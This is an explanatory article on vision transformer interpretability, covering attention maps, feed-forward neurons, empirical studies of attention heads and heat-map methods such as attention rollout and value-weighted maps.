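# Attention maps in vision transformers and their relation to explanations of single neurons

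## How a vision transformer moves and transforms information

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and the design later became the standard architecture for language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. With enough training images, the resulting model matched or beat the convolutional networks that had led computer vision since 2012. The largest version classified 88.55% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

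A vision transformer (ViT) alternates between attention layers, which move information between patches, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each patch. To explain what a trained model computes, researchers draw attention as a heat map over the image, with brighter regions getting more weight, or describe in words what single units of the feed-forward layers, called neurons, respond to. Both kinds of explanation have limitations that follow from the architecture. Heat maps are easy to make, but it is also easy to read too much into them. A bright region shows where the attention weight went, and it takes separate evidence to show that the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model's output depends on. Neuron labels don't describe how attention moves information between patches, because a neuron operates on one patch at a time.

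### From pixels to a prediction

A typical input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The most common models cut it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned matrix maps these to a vector of fixed length D. This vector, called the patch token, represents the patch in all the layers that follow. Using patches reduces computation because attention compares every token with every other. Treating each of the 50,176 pixels as a token would require about 2.5 billion comparisons per head, compared with fewer than 40,000 for patches.

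Dosovitskiy and colleagues put a class token (CLS) in front of the patches, which brings the sequence to 197 tokens. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and its final vector serves as the model's summary of the image. The model also adds a learned vector to each token, called a position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Without position embeddings, shuffling the patches would not change the class token's final vector. The embeddings carry no two-dimensional information at the start of training, but patches close together in the image end up with similar ones.

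The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and each layer adds its output to the vectors already there:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which brings each token's vector to a standard scale before a layer uses it. Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper is about language models, but the arithmetic is the same for images. Earlier layers affect later ones through the stream, which does no processing of its own. After the last block, a linear layer turns the class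 token's vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues published three sizes, which most later work has reused. The last two columns multiply their figures out over all layers.

| Model | Layers | D | Neurons per layer | Heads per layer | Neurons in total | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 12 | 36,864 | 144 |
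| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 | 98,304 | 384 |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 16 | 163,840 | 512 |

A name such as ViT-L/16 gives the model's size (L for "Large") and then the width of a patch in pixels. Smaller patches produce more tokens, and a /8 model has 785 for a 224×224 image.

### Attention: weights and what they multiply

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. In one head, three of these matrices turn the normalised vector x of every token into a query, a key and a value (leaving out bias terms):

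$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

In ViT-Base each of these has length d = 64. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √d, is the score that i gives to j. A softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The attention weight A_ij lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for each reading token i sum to 1 over all tokens j. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by √d because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax to extremes where the gradients used for training are almost zero.

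The softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, even on an image that contains nothing relevant to that head. An unchanged patch can therefore lose weight because another patch scored higher. An attention map shows the class token's weights for the 196 patches, laid out on the 14 by 14 grid. ViT-Base produces 144 of these maps for every image, one per head.

The weights are only half of what a head does. The head also sums the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back to length D. Since all of this is linear, the matrices can move inside the sum:

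$$\mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j = \sum_j A_{ij} \, (W_O W_V x_j)$$

A head therefore adds to token i a sum over source tokens, in which each term is an attention weight times a transformed value vector. Vaswani and colleagues described the heads' outputs as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results. An attention layer's output is thus exactly a sum of contributions, each from one head and one patch. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) base their analysis of an image model on this split in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*.

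A patch's attention weight can differ greatly from its contribution to the prediction. Suppose the class token has attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches, and ignore all other tokens. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that the transformed value vectors measure 0.1, 2 and 1 along the direction that raises the score of the predicted class. Multiplying each weight by its value gives contributions of about 0.07, 0.49 and 0.09, so the patch with the largest weight contributes the least.

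| Patch | Score | Attention weight | Transformed value along the output direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

Patch 1 has the largest weight and would be by far the brightest in an attention map, but it contributes the least, about a tenth of what the head adds in this direction. Patch 2 contributes three quarters with only a quarter of the weight. If a bright patch's transformed value had been negative, that patch would have counted against the prediction.

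In trained models, a token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both the weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply in BERT, a language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to a separator token that has no meaning of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' transformed vectors are short, and shorter where the weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two factors largely cancel. They interpret this as a way for a head to collect little information when it must still put its weight somewhere. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06), and across all tokens the lengths typically stayed within about 22% of their average. In BERT,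 weights are therefore a fair guide to the size of a contribution for most words but a bad one for special tokens, which are the tokens that stand out in a picture of the weights. Length is also an incomplete measure, because a long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, is a small two-layer network:

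$$\mathrm{FeedForward}(x) = W_2 \, \mathrm{GELU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the token's vector from length D to 4D, and the second brings it back to D. Between them stands a non-linearity, the GELU, which passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones to nearly zero. (Vaswani and colleagues used a simpler function that sets every negative number to exactly zero.)

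A neuron is one of the 4D hidden units, and its activation is its value after the GELU:

$$a_n(x_i) = \mathrm{GELU}(w_n \cdot x_i + b_n)$$

Here w_n, the n-th row of W_1, is the pattern the neuron responds to. The neuron then adds its activation times u_n, the n-th column of W_2, to the residual stream of the same token. The input pattern w_n and the output vector u_n need not resemble each other, so a label for what activates the neuron does not describe how its output affects later computation.

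Researchers have good reason to label neurons rather than the coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that the stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that touch it, and the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate of the stream therefore means nothing in particular. Rotating the hidden layer would change the result, because the GELU acts on each unit separately. That makes neurons natural candidates for units of meaning, though each neuron may not have just one meaning.

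### Only attention crosses between tokens

Vaswani and colleagues write that the feed-forward network acts on each position "separately and identically". In a ViT, the same 3,072 neurons of a layer therefore run 197 times, once for each token, with no exchange between the runs. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) extends this point to the other components. Layer normalisation, the value matrix and the output matrix also work on one token at a time, and information passes between tokens only when the layer applies the attention weights.

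The class token, for example, begins as the same vector for every image, and the feed-forward layers can only compute functions of what it already contains. Without the attention layers, the model would give the same prediction for every image. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) note in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that a loss that depends only on the class token forces attention to bring in information from the patches, which are the only part of the input that varies.

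Elhage and colleagues stress a further separation within each head. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and in what form it passes this on. An attention map shows only the result of the query and key matrices.

Still, the two kinds of layer interact. Attention heads compute queries and keys from the residual stream, which by the middle of the network contains the output of thousands of neurons. A neuron that responds to fur at one patch can make a later head give that patch more weight. An explanation of neurons could therefore capture something about attention.

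### Models and tools

The training task strongly affects what a model's tokens contain, even when the architecture stays the same. The original ViT is a supervised model, trained to predict the labels of as many as 303 million images. Touvron and colleagues trained the same architecture on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, with a better training recipe, and reached 81.8% accuracy with a Base-size model. They call these models DeiT. Some versions have an extra token that learns to reproduce the predictions of a second network.

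Other models learn without labels. The masked autoencoder (MAE), from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), receives a random quarter of the patches, and a small decoder network reconstructs the pixels of the missing three quarters. The decoder is discarded after training. DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. DINO's attention maps became well known because they trace the outlines of objects. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) kept that objective for the class token and added one for the patches, in which the student must match the teacher's output at patches that are masked only in the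 student's input. The model was trained on 142 million curated images. In DeiT the training signal reaches patch tokens only through attention, whereas in DINOv2 it also applies to them directly, so there is no reason to expect the same attention maps from both.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and captions and used them to train CLIP, which consists of an image encoder, in some versions a ViT, and a text encoder. Both encoders produce vectors in the same space. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP can then classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on labelled examples of the classes. It encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class and picks the class whose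 text vector is most similar to the image vector.

This shared space has made CLIP a popular subject for interpretability research. Its image vector is a linear projection of the class token's final vector, which is a sum of the outputs of all layers. Gandelsman and colleagues show that one can therefore project the contribution of a single head or patch into the same space and compare it with words. The final normalisation complicates the algebra, and they treat it separately. Much of this work uses OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation trained on other data.

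A linear probe, one of two tools that recur in studies of all these models, is a single linear layer trained on the outputs of a frozen model to test what information such a layer can extract. Kaiming He and colleagues got 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet from a probe on their ViT-Large, but 84.9% when they fine-tuned the whole model with labels. When they cut the decoder used in pre-training from eight blocks to one, the probe's accuracy fell to 65.5%, while the fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed. A low probe score can therefore mean that the information is present in a form that a linear layer cannot use, and a high score does not establish that the model itself uses the information.

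Mean-ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a component, such as a head or a whole layer. The researcher replaces the component's output with its average over many images and measures how much accuracy falls. This keeps what the component adds on every image and removes what varies between images. The result depends on which routes the replacement affects: the component's direct path to the output, the paths through later attention heads that *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) isolates, or everything downstream at once. Ablating the same neuron along different routes can therefore give very different results.

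### What labels for every neuron would leave open

Correct labels for all 36,864 neurons in a ViT-Base would show what the feed-forward layers detected in any image, at every patch and every depth. But the attention layers, which hold about a third of the weights in the blocks, contain no neurons, so the labels would not show which patches each of the 144 heads drew on or what it carried from them to the class token.

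How serious this omission is depends on how much of the missing information could be worked out from the neuron labels, since queries and keys depend partly on what neurons have written. Some evidence from language models suggests that the omission is serious. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) review their group's earlier attempts to trace a model's computation through interpretable units that replaced its feed-forward neurons. Those attempts took the attention patterns as given, but for many prompts, the reason a head attended where it did was the central part of the computation. This may not hold for image classifiers, which do a different job and whose attention may be simpler or more redundant. It therefore remains an open question what would still be unknown about a vision transformer if every neuron had a correct label.

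## What attention does in trained vision transformers

Every attention head can draw on any patch of the image. The architecture does not favour near patches over distant ones, or objects over background, so any such bias in a trained model comes from training. Most research describes these biases by averaging attention weights over thousands of images. A few experiments instead remove part of the attention and record what the model can no longer do, which is better evidence of what the model uses attention for.

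### Near and far attention

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the measure that most later work relies on, the attention distance. It is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the attention weights. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, write it for one head as

$$\mathrm{Distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\tilde A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert}{\Delta}$$

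where N is the number of patches, p_i is the place of patch i on the grid and Δ is the length of the grid's diagonal. The weights Ã leave out the class token, which has no place in the image, and are rescaled to sum to 1 again. A head in which every patch attends only to itself scores 0. On the 8 by 8 grid used in their experiments, a head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.42, and a head in which every patch attended only to a direct neighbour would score about 0.10.

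Distance alone doesn't distinguish a head that picks out one neighbour from a head that spreads its weight over the whole neighbourhood. Santiago Toledo and Martínez therefore add the entropy of the weights:

$$\mathrm{Entropy} = -\frac{1}{N\ln N}\sum_i\sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\ln\tilde A_{ij}$$

This is 0 when each patch puts all its weight on a single patch and 1 when it spreads the weight evenly.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while in others each patch attended to nearby patches. Attention distance increased with depth. Local attention was weaker in hybrid models, where a convolutional network processes the image first. This suggests that local heads serve a similar function to early convolutions, which combine only neighbouring pixels.

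In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) confirmed the pattern in models pre-trained on 300 million images. The two lowest layers had both near and far heads, and the two highest had only far heads. When they trained the Large and Huge models on ImageNet alone, near attention did not develop in the early layers, and accuracy was much lower. They concluded that a large model needs a lot of data to learn near attention.

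The training recipe also matters. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small ViT, with 8 layers and 2.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images. The most local head had a distance of 0.316 when the images were only cropped and flipped, and 0.008 with a modern recipe. They then added and removed parts of the recipe one by one and traced the difference to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The most local head's distance was at most 0.024 in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. They attribute this to CutMix forcing the model to classify from parts of images. The experiment shows that near attention does not require millions of images, but it doesn't show that CutMix would have had the same effect in the far larger models of Raghu and colleagues.

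The value of 0.008 is also very low. The nearest neighbour is 0.10 away, so at least 92% of the weight in that head must have stayed on the reading patch itself, which means the head moves hardly any information between patches.

The order of near and far attention also depends on the training task. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ViT-B/16 models: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO and MoCo-v3 (which both learn from different views of the same image), and MAE and BEiT (which both fill in hidden parts of images). In all six, the average attention distance was fairly high in the first layers and fell around layers 3 to 6, so it did not simply grow with depth. After that it rose in the first four models and stayed lower in MAE and BEiT, whose last layers kept a mixture of near and far heads. Walmer and colleagues think this is because MAE and BEiT have to reconstruct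 every region of the image.

### Heads that follow position and heads that follow content

Two heads with the same attention distance can behave very differently. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted the 144 heads of a 12-layer ViT by their patterns on 1,000 ImageNet images. They kept only the strongest weights in each head's patch-to-patch matrix, compressed the matrices with a small neural network and looked for clusters. Some heads each formed their own tight cluster, which means that they had the same pattern on every image. In the second layer, for example, each patch attended to its right neighbour in one head, and to the neighbour below, to the left and above in three others. Four heads in the third layer did the same. Patches at the edge of the image that lacked the relevant neighbour attended to the class token instead.

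Other heads, mostly in higher layers, had patterns that changed with the image. In some, many patches attended to the same few patches, such as those showing a cat's face. In others, the patches of one object attended to each other. Li, Wang and colleagues counted 13 patterns in all, which they built from four basic ones.

Walmer and colleagues centred each patch's attention map on the reading patch, averaged the maps over 5,000 images, and found heads with a fixed offset in all six of their models. They argue that ViTs need such heads because a head that covers its neighbourhood symmetrically cannot register whether one feature is to the left or right of another. The argument is plausible, but finding such heads in six models doesn't prove that they are necessary.

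Pruning one attention head at a time can make a useful function look unimportant if another head also performs it. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed the second-layer head in which each patch attends to the patch above, that layer's output changed a lot but the final prediction hardly changed, because a head in the third layer performs the same function and makes up for the loss.

Pruning a head by setting its attention weights to zero can also make the head look more informative than it is. When Li, Wang and colleagues pruned heads this way, one of the two with the largest effect on predictions was a first-layer head in which the class token attends almost entirely to itself. At that depth the class token is the same vector for every image, so the head adds nearly the same vector to it each time. Zeroing the weights removes this constant along with everything else the head adds, while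 mean-ablation would have kept it. The head's large effect therefore isn't evidence that it carries information about the image.

Heads in the last layer whose attention depends on image content can have opposite effects on the same prediction. In a photograph with sunglasses and a sports jersey, the class token attended to the face in one head and to the jersey in another. Removing the face head lowered the probability of "sunglass", and removing the jersey head raised it.

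### What queries and keys match on

A head that follows content may attend to tokens that resemble the reading token, which would group the parts of an object, or to tokens that differ from it, which would add context. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, using 16 models and 2,001 images that each contain one odd object among a group of similar ones. For one patch on the odd object and one on the group, they measured how much attention went to the same kind of object, the other kind and the background. In most models, attention to the same kind of object dominated in early layers, and the share going to the other kind and the background grew with depth.

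They then looked for the cause in the weights. Leaving out the scaling factor, the score that token i gives to token j depends on the product of the query and key matrices, and a singular value decomposition splits this product into pairs of directions:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\,(x_i^\top u_n)(v_n^\top x_j)$$

In each pair, a reading token with a component along u_n gives a higher score to tokens with a component along v_n, and σ_n is the strength of the pair. Similar tokens attend to each other when u_n and v_n point the same way, and the head links two different kinds of content when they are perpendicular. Some pairs are easy to interpret, such as one that links two parts of an object. Pan and colleagues averaged the cosine between u_n and v_n, giving stronger pairs more weight. This average was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching zero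 by the middle layers in some models.

The exceptions were DINO, DeiT, the largest ViTs and SimMIM (a model that learns to reconstruct masked pixels), where the similarity rose again in the last few layers. This rise mostly disappeared in SimMIM after fine-tuning on classification. Pan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction requires consistency between neighbouring tokens, whereas classification benefits from collecting different kinds of evidence. The SimMIM comparison supports this, since the architecture is the same before and after fine-tuning.

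A pair of directions may also encode where a patch is rather than what it shows. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by splitting the token at position p into three parts:

$$x_p(\text{image}) = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(\text{image})$$

Here μ is the average over all images and positions, μ_p is the difference between the average at position p and μ, and c_p, the content, is the remainder. The study applied this decomposition to a supervised ViT-B/16 and to a DINOv2 model with registers, which are extra tokens without image content. In both models, most of the interaction between queries and keys involved content, matched either with other content or with position. DINOv2 had more interaction between content and position than the supervised model at every layer. Heads tended to specialise in content, in position or in a mixture, which supports the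 division that Li, Wang and colleagues had drawn from the attention patterns. The decline in similarity with depth also reappeared in both models.

The paper calls the content part semantic, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. By definition, c_p contains everything that varies between images at a given position, including lighting, colour and anything that earlier layers have brought in from other patches.

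### Object outlines and the training task

DINO's class-token maps are the best-known example of attention that follows content. Caron and colleagues found that different heads in the last layer picked out different objects or parts, including small ones such as a flag. To measure this, they took the patches with the most attention, up to 60% of a head's total, and compared them with hand-drawn object masks on the PASCAL VOC12 images. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together, and it is reported for each model's best head.

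| Training | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |

The supervised models scored only slightly higher than models with random weights. DINO scored much higher, at 45.9, but its maps are still far from accurate outlines. This is unsurprising, because the maps are smooth and were not trained to be masks.

The last layer alone makes supervised models look worse than they are, however. Walmer and colleagues made the same kind of comparison at every layer and found that the overlap with objects levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six models. MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT reached scores similar to DINO's. In the supervised model and CLIP, the overlap then dropped around the middle of the network, where the maps turned into sparse patterns that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent relation to the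 scene. Yet the tokens of these two models became more useful for classification in the same layers. Walmer and colleagues suspect that earlier layers process the layout of the scene and late layers compute the decision. High-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors, can also cause bright spots unrelated to objects.

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, grouped patches by the similarity of their last-layer keys and found that the groups matched objects far less well in the newer DINOv2 and DINOv3 than in DINO. To find out why, they gave the models images of pure noise, in which no patch has anything in common with its neighbours. The keys of DINOv2 and DINOv3 still formed regular patterns across the grid, such as smooth waves. On real photographs, the few directions responsible for these patterns accounted for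 53% of the variance between patches in the Base-size DINOv2 and 65% in DINOv3, and they largely determined which patches counted as similar.

When Lin and colleagues scaled these directions down without retraining, the method located an object in 65.4% of images for DINOv2, up from 47.7%, and in 68.1% for DINOv3, up from 42.5%. The information about objects was therefore already present. They traced the patterns to the patch-level loss that DINOv2 adds to DINO's objective. The patterns persisted up to the last layer in a model trained from scratch with that loss, but faded in a model trained on the same data without it. The study concerns keys rather than class-token maps, so it revises the finding about DINO's maps only indirectly. But attention weights depend on keys, so a pattern in the keys can appear in a map.

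### Experiments that cut attention

These measurements don't show what the model would lose without the attention. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tested this with the model's own classifier. A ViT normally applies this classifier only to the class token, but it can also be applied to patch tokens, which have the same length. In the last block of a ViT-B/32, the classifier ranked the correct class first for 60.73% of patch tokens, even though the model isn't trained to represent the class in them.

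Setting every attention weight from one patch token to another to zero reduced the figure to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Removing the attention between the patch tokens and the class token did not change the original figure. The patch tokens therefore get their class information from each other, not from the class token.

The cut removes both the heads with fixed patterns and those whose patterns depend on content. It also gives later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, which may cause some of the damage. The result is strong evidence that patch tokens depend on exchanging information with one another, but it doesn't show which heads or layers matter most.

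To study what information tokens exchange, Vilas and colleagues used segmentation labels to separate object patches from background patches, then removed one group or the other from the input. Without the object, fewer background tokens represented the correct class, but more than a third still did. Background tokens thus seem to get some of their information about the class from the object and some from surroundings that often appear with it. Object tokens also represented the class less well without the background.

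In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tested when the class token collects information from the patch tokens. They let the patch tokens attend only to each other in the first 11 layers of a ViT-B/16. They ran the class token through those layers separately, without an image, and inserted the resulting vector at layer 12. This vector is the same for every image, so the class token could collect image information in only one attention layer. Without retraining, the model still classified 78.61% of images correctly, compared with 84.20% for the intact model.

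| Change to the model | What was measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention between different patches (ViT-B/32) | Patch tokens with the correct class first | 60.73% | 0.12% |
| No attention between patches and class token (ViT-B/32) | Patch tokens with the correct class first | 60.73% | unchanged |
| Object patches removed (ViT-B/32) | Background tokens with the correct class first | 56.24% | 38.68% |
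| Background patches removed (ViT-B/32) | Object tokens with the correct class first | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Class token kept apart until layer 12 (ViT-B/16) | Images classified correctly | 84.20% | 78.61% |

Recognition thus takes place mostly in the patch tokens, and the class token can collect the result at the very end. Consistent with this, Raghu and colleagues found that layers in the first half of the network add little to the class token relative to what it already holds, and change the patch tokens more. In the second half this is reversed. The loss of 5.6 percentage points suggests that the class token's updates in earlier layers contribute something, though part of the loss may again be due to the unfamiliar vector.

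Ghiasi and colleagues also applied the classifier to single patch tokens after the last layer. With one patch token, it classified 75.75% of images correctly on average, and 80.16% at the best position. They conclude that the last layer works much like averaging over the whole image, leaving roughly the same information in all tokens. By contrast, Raghu and colleagues had found that late patch tokens in their models were still most similar to their own patch of the image, and that classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly.

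The two results conflict less than they seem to. A vector of 768 numbers can encode both the class of the image and the details of one patch. The methods also differ. Raghu and colleagues trained new classifiers on ten examples per class, while Ghiasi and colleagues used the model's existing classifier.

### What a bright patch contains

These experiments affect how one should read an attention map. By the time a late head attends to a patch, earlier attention layers have added values from other patches to that patch's residual stream, and feed-forward layers have computed on the mixture. Only the stream's starting vector is sure to depend on the patch's own pixels alone. If the class token attends strongly to a patch of sky beside a bird, it may be picking up information about the bird that an earlier head moved there. Similarly, low attention to a patch on the bird doesn't show that its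 pixels had no influence, because other tokens may have picked up information from them several layers earlier.

The amount of mixing depends on the layer. Raghu and colleagues computed how strongly the token at the centre of the image responds to small changes in each pixel. In early layers it responded mainly to nearby pixels. About halfway through the network it responded to pixels across most of the image, though still most strongly to its own patch. The 75.75% figure for single patch tokens exaggerates the mixing behind a last-layer map, because it describes the tokens after the last layer. The map shows attention to the tokens that enter that layer, which Ghiasi and colleagues found to be more local.

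A feed-forward neuron that is active at one patch late in the network may also be responding to something that attention brought there from elsewhere. Many neurons do respond to what is in their own patch. One in layer 5, for example, was active on the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard sitting on it. In the first attention layer, each patch token still contains only its own pixels and position, so one can safely read the attention maps patch by patch. But many heads in the lowest layers attend by position regardless of what the image shows, so one can often learn little about the image from these maps.

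## Methods that turn attention into a heat map

ViT-Base computes 144 class-token attention maps for every image, and a method has to reduce them to one heat map. The oldest methods use only the attention weights. Newer ones also use the value vectors that the weights multiply, the score of a chosen class, or the feed-forward layers. Each addition corrects a fault in earlier heat maps, but most also introduce an assumption about how information moves through the model.

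### The raw map of the last layer

After the last attention layer, nothing can bring more patch information to the class token. The simplest heat map therefore shows that layer alone, with the class token's weight for each patch j averaged over the H heads:

$$M_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(L,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,j}$$

Here L is the number of layers. Plotting software enlarges the 14 by 14 grid to the size of the image and usually stretches the brightness so that the lowest score is dark and the highest is bright. Because of this stretching, even a nearly uniform map has a bright spot.

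The raw attention map uses neither the values nor the feed-forward layers, and it is the same for every class. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) point out in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* that it stops at the last attention layer and uses nothing from the classifier that follows. For example, researchers often train a small classifier on top of a frozen DINO model, and a photograph's map is then the same whether that classifier sorts images by species or by time of day. Likewise, a photograph of a dog beside a cat gets one map for both animals.

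### Attention rollout

The raw map also treats each token in the last layer as if it still represented only its own patch. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. Rollout treats the network as a graph in which an attention weight is the proportion of information that one token passes to another. It multiplies the weights along each path to get the amount that travels by that path, then adds up all paths to get the total.

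The graph also needs an edge from each token to itself, because the residual stream keeps what a token already contains. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads of each layer, give the residual stream the same share as attention, and multiply the layers:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\,\bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12\, I, \qquad \mathrm{Rollout} = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

The bar stands for the average over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each token attending only to itself. The heat map is the class token's row of the product.

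Take a model with two layers, a class token and two patches. After averaging with the identity, the first layer looks like this:

| Reading token | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Patch 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The class token's row in the second layer is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Rollout uses these three numbers to weight the three rows of the first layer:

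$$0.6\,(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1) + 0.1\,(0,\,0.75,\,0.25) + 0.3\,(0,\,0.05,\,0.95) = (0.36,\,0.27,\,0.37)$$

The patches score between 0.27 and 0.37, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in the second layer alone. Of patch 1's 0.27, 0.18 comes from information the class token took from the patch in the first layer and kept, which a map of the second layer would miss. Another 0.075 comes through patch 1's own token and 0.015 through patch 2's token.

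The result depends heavily on the equal split between attention and the residual stream. Without the identity matrix, the class token's weights in the second layer would be (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and multiplying the unaveraged matrices would give the patches 0.28 and 0.68. In a real model, the right split depends on the length of the vector that attention adds relative to the one already in the stream, which varies by layer and token. In the first half of the ViTs that Raghu and colleagues studied, layers add little to the class token, so giving attention a fixed weight of one half overstates its role there.

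Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow from the class token to each patch. In the example, this gives 0.45 for patch 1 and 0.50 for patch 2. The algorithm handles each patch separately, so the scores need not sum to 1. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, which is a serious obstacle with 197 tokens.

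They tested both methods on language models. For a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, both methods matched the effect of blanking out words far better than the raw attention weights did, but both methods and the raw weights matched the reference gradients poorly for a larger sentiment classifier. They advise caution because both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

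Multiplying many layers can also make the maps of different tokens alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between two rows of the rollout matrix P:

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j \lvert P_{ij} - P_{kj}\rvert$$

The coefficient is 1 if two tokens draw on entirely different sources and 0 if all rows are the same. When it is small, every row is close to the average row, so a class-token map shows which patches all tokens drew on and little about the class token in particular. Biccari and colleagues found that rows became more alike with depth in transformers trained to predict people's age from tables of metabolic measurements. They did not test images, but the theorem applies to any rollout matrix. They stress that similar rows alone are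 not evidence that a model has learned anything, since products of such matrices can converge for purely mathematical reasons.

Rollout is no more class-specific than the raw map. It uses every layer's attention weights, but it contains no values and no feed-forward layers.

### Maps weighted by the size of the values

Kobayashi and colleagues replaced each attention weight with the length of the vector that the weight multiplies. Over all heads of a layer, the score of source token j for reading token i is

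$$N_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} x_j \Big\rVert$$

If a heat map shows each patch's attention weight multiplied by the length of its transformed vector, a patch with a large weight but a short vector would appear dark. To cover several layers, one can rescale the rows of each layer's matrix to sum to 1 and multiply the matrices, as in attention rollout.

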